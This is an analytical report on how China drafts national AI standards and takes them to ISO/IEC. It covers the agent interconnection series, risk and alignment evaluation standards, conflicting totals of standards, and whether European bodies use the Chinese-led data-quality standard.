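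Foreign participation is also limited. According to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company involved in those two large-model standards, and the 114 people on the roster include one from AMD and one from Microsoft. Helping to draft a standard doesn't guarantee that the subcommittee's priorities will suit a foreign supplier. Nvidia worked on the server benchmark, but CESI describes TC28's work on matching software to hardware as a response to the "ecosystem monopoly" of Nvidia's chips and two American software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

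## How standards are drafted and carried to ISO and IEC

### From proposal to publication

A national AI standard starts as a proposal, often from companies. According to SESEC, for example, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud have led work on a scale for rating how well a business uses AI, and the scale became a project in October 2025. Each project that SAC approves gets a number such as 20231740-T-469. The first four digits are the year, and the letter is T for a voluntary standard (GB/T) or Z for a technical guidance document (GB/Z). A working group of the AI subcommittee then writes the draft, which goes through public comment, technical review and SAC's final approval before publication.

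Drafts can change substantially during development. Fifteen technical committees held a seminar in July 2025 on three documents about large models for industry. Participants wanted changes to the titles, key definitions, scope and structure, according to SESEC.

Some texts begin as association standards, years before SAC approves a national project. The chips and systems group produced four between 2021 and 2023, on server performance, accelerator interfaces and the scheduling of computing power. By July 2025 all four had a national counterpart with a very similar title. The gap of two to four years gave companies time to try the methods.

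### Why many projects start as GB/Z documents

Many of the subcommittee's newer projects are GB/Z documents, mainly because these are quicker to write. The three documents on industrial models were due to take nine months. By comparison, GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary standard on AI risk, has a project number from 2023 and was published in October 2025. The working groups also chose the GB/Z form for work on making different AI chips work together, because the chips are immature.

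The subcommittee treats a GB/Z partly as a trial. Experts at its December 2025 meetings said that the documents on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) would go through a pilot phase in real applications. SAC could then convert them into voluntary standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. A company that ignores a GB/Z because it is only guidance may therefore see the same text return as a voluntary or mandatory standard.

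The seven-part series on agent interconnection shows how fast this route can be. In July 2025 CESI compared its planned framework for agent protocols with two American protocols. Anthropic's MCP connects an agent to outside tools and data, and Google's A2A lets agents communicate with each other. CESI wanted a domestic system "to ensure industrial safety and controllability", and it counted MCP among the de facto standards that strengthen the American position.

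By December the series was on SESEC's list of GB/Z projects in development:

| Part | Subject | Project number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | 20254281-Z-469 |
| 2 | Agent identity codes | 20254969-Z-469 |
| 3 | Identity management | 20254970-Z-469 |
| 4 | Descriptions of agents | 20254971-Z-469 |
| 5 | Discovery of other agents | 20254972-Z-469 |
| 6 | Interaction between agents | 20254973-Z-469 |
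| 7 | Use of tools | 20254974-Z-469 |

Part 7 deals with the same subject as MCP, and parts 4 to 6 deal with much the same subjects as A2A. CESI did not explain whether an agent built for the American protocols would also conform to the Chinese documents, which is what a foreign developer would most need to know.

All seven parts were out by 26 June 2026, when the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported their release in *AI进化速递丨《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026), so none took more than 18 months from its project number. Yicai calls them "national standards", which doesn't make clear whether SAC issued them as GB/Z documents or upgraded them first. GB/Z is more likely, since the pilot phase was supposed to come before any conversion.

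A GB/Z can matter commercially without being converted. Another series from the 2025 list grades the intelligence of phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. By June 2026 the government was presenting the series as a way to expose "fake smart" products and support industrial policy, according to Yicai's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026). If officials tie support for manufacturers to a product's grade, manufacturers that want the support will have to follow the guidance, even though it is formally optional.

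### Standards on risk, alignment and large models

GB/T 46347-2025 is a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. It takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894:2023, the international guidance on the subject, and adds its own assessment model, with graded risk levels, risk elements and requirements for the capability to manage them. It uses a quantitative method to determine the level of an AI product. SESEC therefore classes the standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of the international text.

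ISO/IEC 23894 guides an organisation through a process, while the Chinese standard also produces a grade that a customer or regulator could use to compare products. SESEC does not give the number of levels or the formula, so it is hard to tell how much a grade depends on the assessor's judgement.

The standard's project number shows that work had begun two years before the State Council's "AI+" action plan of August 2025, so the plan can't have been the reason for starting it. SESEC nevertheless presents the standard as a response to the plan, which made trustworthy AI a key task and probably gave the standard more political weight.

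A separate GB/Z project, 20252039-Z-469, covers how to evaluate the alignment of large language models, or how far their behaviour matches human intentions and values. Both the trustworthiness group and the models and algorithms group listed it in July 2025. The evaluation might cover similar ground to CESI's wider system for testing models, whose security benchmark puts "value alignment" beside legal compliance and privacy protection. That is closer to checking a model's output against social and legal norms than to testing whether it would deceive its developers or resist their control. SESEC's December list of the models group's work in progress does not include the project, and SESEC does not report its publication.

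In July 2025, CESI listed 21 national standards on safety and governance, but 11 were still only proposals. Three had final GB/T numbers, and their titles mark them as the work of TC260, the security committee. Seven of the 21 appear to belong to TC28.

The large-model series, GB/T 45288, had progressed further. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 covers tests and metrics, and Part 3 covers how to assess the maturity of a provider's service. The series supports government rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) and on generative AI services. CESI describes it as China's first national framework for evaluating large models. Planned parts on computer vision and multimodal models are GB/T projects, while those on code and speech are GB/Z projects.

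The first three parts of the large-model series almost certainly came out by early July 2025. SESEC's December report gives 29 December 2025, but this is probably a mistake. SESEC's own July report already treats three large-model standards as published, and CESI's slides of 8 July show all three parts with final numbers. The numbering is also more consistent with the earlier date. GB/T 45280 and GB/T 45401, whose numbers fall on either side of the series, were both out by July, and the much higher-numbered GB/T 46347 followed in October.

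### Generative AI risk at home and abroad

As a mirror committee, the AI subcommittee can bring international standards into China and take Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC. By July 2025, its basic standards group had adopted two ISO/IEC SC 42 standards, one on AI terminology and one on AI management systems. Chinese experts are writing the international and national texts on generative AI risk at the same time.

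The international text, ISO/IEC TS 25568, gives guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems, and China leads the project. ISO and IEC use a technical specification (TS) when a subject is not ready for a full standard. The main drafters of the Chinese proposal come from Alibaba Cloud. They also contribute to the international document and used its framework for the national draft.

SESEC's observers asked whether China would then adopt the international text. An Alibaba Cloud expert replied that the text's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and that the drafters would adapt them. The changes would be too large for even a modified adoption. Many Chinese experts at the December 2025 meeting still wanted to publish the national standard quickly, even before the international one, to set early rules for the domestic industry and gain a first-mover advantage.

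In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), Jia Yijun, a CESI expert, says Chinese model companies can cite the international document directly in product development, content review, model evaluation and compliance. This is hard to reconcile with what the Alibaba Cloud expert said a year earlier. The text may have changed, or Jia may mean the general process and not the detailed specifications. If the earlier account still holds, Chinese companies will mainly use a substantially different national version of the international document that China is leading.

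The same article calls the document the world's first proposed international standard for governing generative AI. The word "proposed" limits the claim to who started first, so it doesn't cover who uses the resulting standard.

### China's place in ISO/IEC SC 42

China had 106 registered experts in ISO/IEC SC 42 in July 2025, while the United States had over 400 and the European Union had over 300, according to CESI's slides from that month. In late 2026 officials put China's total at 155, but the Chinese term refers to registrations, so an expert who sits in two working groups may be counted twice. Officials also gave a figure of nearly 400 experts, which covers AI work across all of ISO and IEC.

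Chinese experts convene two of the subcommittee's five working groups, WG2 on data and WG5 on computational approaches. CESI's July slides mention only WG5, so the WG2 post probably came in the second half of 2025. A convenor runs a group's meetings and steers its drafts towards consensus, but cannot impose a text on the other countries.

By December 2025 Chinese experts had led six published documents:

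| Document | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024 | Process for ensuring data quality | International standard |
| ISO/IEC 5392:2024 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Measuring how well models classify | Technical specification |
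| ISO/IEC TR 17903:2024 | Overview of machine learning hardware | Technical report |
| ISO/IEC TR 24372:2021 | Overview of computational approaches | Technical report |

The two technical reports only give information. Four of the six documents came from WG5, the group that China has convened longest. Of the six, the controllability specification deals most directly with safety.

Five more were in progress. One was the generative AI guidance, and another was a successor to the 2022 specification on classification. The other three covered a framework for describing models, more efficient training, and ways of adding knowledge to pretrained models.

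CESI counted 81 ISO/IEC SC 42 standards in July 2025, of which the EU had led 31, China nine and the United States eight. Three of China's nine were unfinished, so the total may include other drafts too. China's share was much larger at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where CESI credited it with 96 of 100 standards from a group on AI in multimedia. Claims about China's weight in "international AI standards" therefore depend heavily on which organisation they refer to.

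### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Chinese AI standards run from 27 to 344, mostly because they count different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 27 | Published national standards |
| July 2025 | 280 | Planned portfolio: 83 national and 197 sector standards |
| December 2025 | 344 | The same portfolio: 136 national and 208 sector standards |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | National standards issued since the start of 2025 |
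| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key AI standards", type not stated |
| November 2026 | 78 | International projects that China leads, including drafts |

The figure that has caused the most confusion is 83, which SESEC's July plenary report gives as the number of published national standards. SESEC's news item on the standards week, which describes the general group's work report, instead lists 27 published, 20 in development and three in early research. In December SESEC described the 83 as part of the planned portfolio, which must be right.

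The breakdown supports this. The news item lists 25 published sector standards, 127 in development and 45 in early research, which add up to the portfolio's 197. The national figures account for only 50 of the 83, leaving 33 unexplained. These may be proposals that SAC had not yet approved.

At the same meeting, the subcommittee's working groups reported 43 published standards and 87 in development. The published count is higher than the 27 national standards, probably because the groups also count association standards, as the trustworthiness and chips groups did in their own reports.

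The June 2026 figure came from SAC. It seems to include GB/Z documents, because SAC's examples include the series on grading smart devices. If SAC counts each part of a series, the total can also rise quickly. The smart device series has nine parts, and the agent series has seven.

The August figure came from Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT. According to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), Xin said China had developed nearly 200 key standards. Going by the other figures, this is too many to be national standards alone. It probably includes MIIT's sector standards, and perhaps finished drafts awaiting publication.

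The November figure of 78 covers international work, which Wang (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, divides into 29 projects on foundations and 49 for industries such as manufacturing and urban services. Some are published, including standards on managing data in water systems, but others have only just been approved as projects. Most are outside ISO/IEC SC 42, where China had led or was leading 11 documents a year earlier. Coincidentally, China is also translating 78 of its national standards into 12 languages, and both figures appear in the news.

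### The targets for 2026

The 2024 guidelines from MIIT and its partners called for more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, the use of standards in more than 1,000 companies, and participation in more than 20 international standards.

China has very probably met the target for new standards. SAC alone had issued more than 40 in the 18 months to June 2026, so fewer than a dozen others, national or sector, would be enough. MIIT's sector programme had 127 standards in development in mid-2025. The one doubt is whether GB/Z documents were meant to count toward the target in the guidelines.

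The international target was easy to meet because it required only participation, and Chinese experts sit in every ISO/IEC SC 42 working group. Even if only projects led by China are counted, the total of 78 is well above the target of 20. The target for companies matters more, since a standard achieves little if nobody uses it, but none of the official totals for 2026 includes the number of users.

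### Who uses Chinese-led standards abroad

Chinese officials say China has moved from active participation to leadership in international AI standards. Their best example of foreign use is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) reports Fan Kefeng of CESI as saying that EU bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. In Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), China's National Data Administration extended the claim to more than 30 European countries. The Administration also credited the standard to China's national data committee, although SESEC lists it among the achievements of the AI subcommittee's experts.

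CEN, one of the European standards organisations, did approve the text without changes on 18 May 2025, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The national standards bodies of 34 countries then had to make it a national standard by November 2025 and withdraw any conflicting standards. This explains the "more than 30 countries", which include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye as well as the EU's members.

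The claim about compliance is much weaker. The catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. Parts 1 to 3 of the same data-quality series took effect in Estonia on the same day, so Europe adopted a set of international standards and did not single out the part China had led.

Europe is writing its own data standard for the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC for harmonised standards, including one on the governance and quality of datasets. Following harmonised standards can give a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outlines a June 2025 draft of the data standard, with sections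 on poisoned data and the removal of bias. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft prEN 18284, which appears to be the same project, among the main work related to the Act.

A company could still use ISO/IEC 5259-4 to organise its data work before an assessment, and "technical reference" may mean only that. But following it does not give a company the legal benefit of a harmonised standard, and Chinese officials have not named a European authority that uses it to assess compliance.

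Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly of China making its standards available. It has published foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards, some in Khmer and Lao, and has started joint standards projects with Cambodia and Laos. These efforts could lead to adoption, particularly in countries with few AI standards of their own. Sun Wei, a deputy director at the market regulator, told People's Daily that Chinese companies still face considerable difficulties with compliance certification and trade abroad because laws and technical standards differ between countries.
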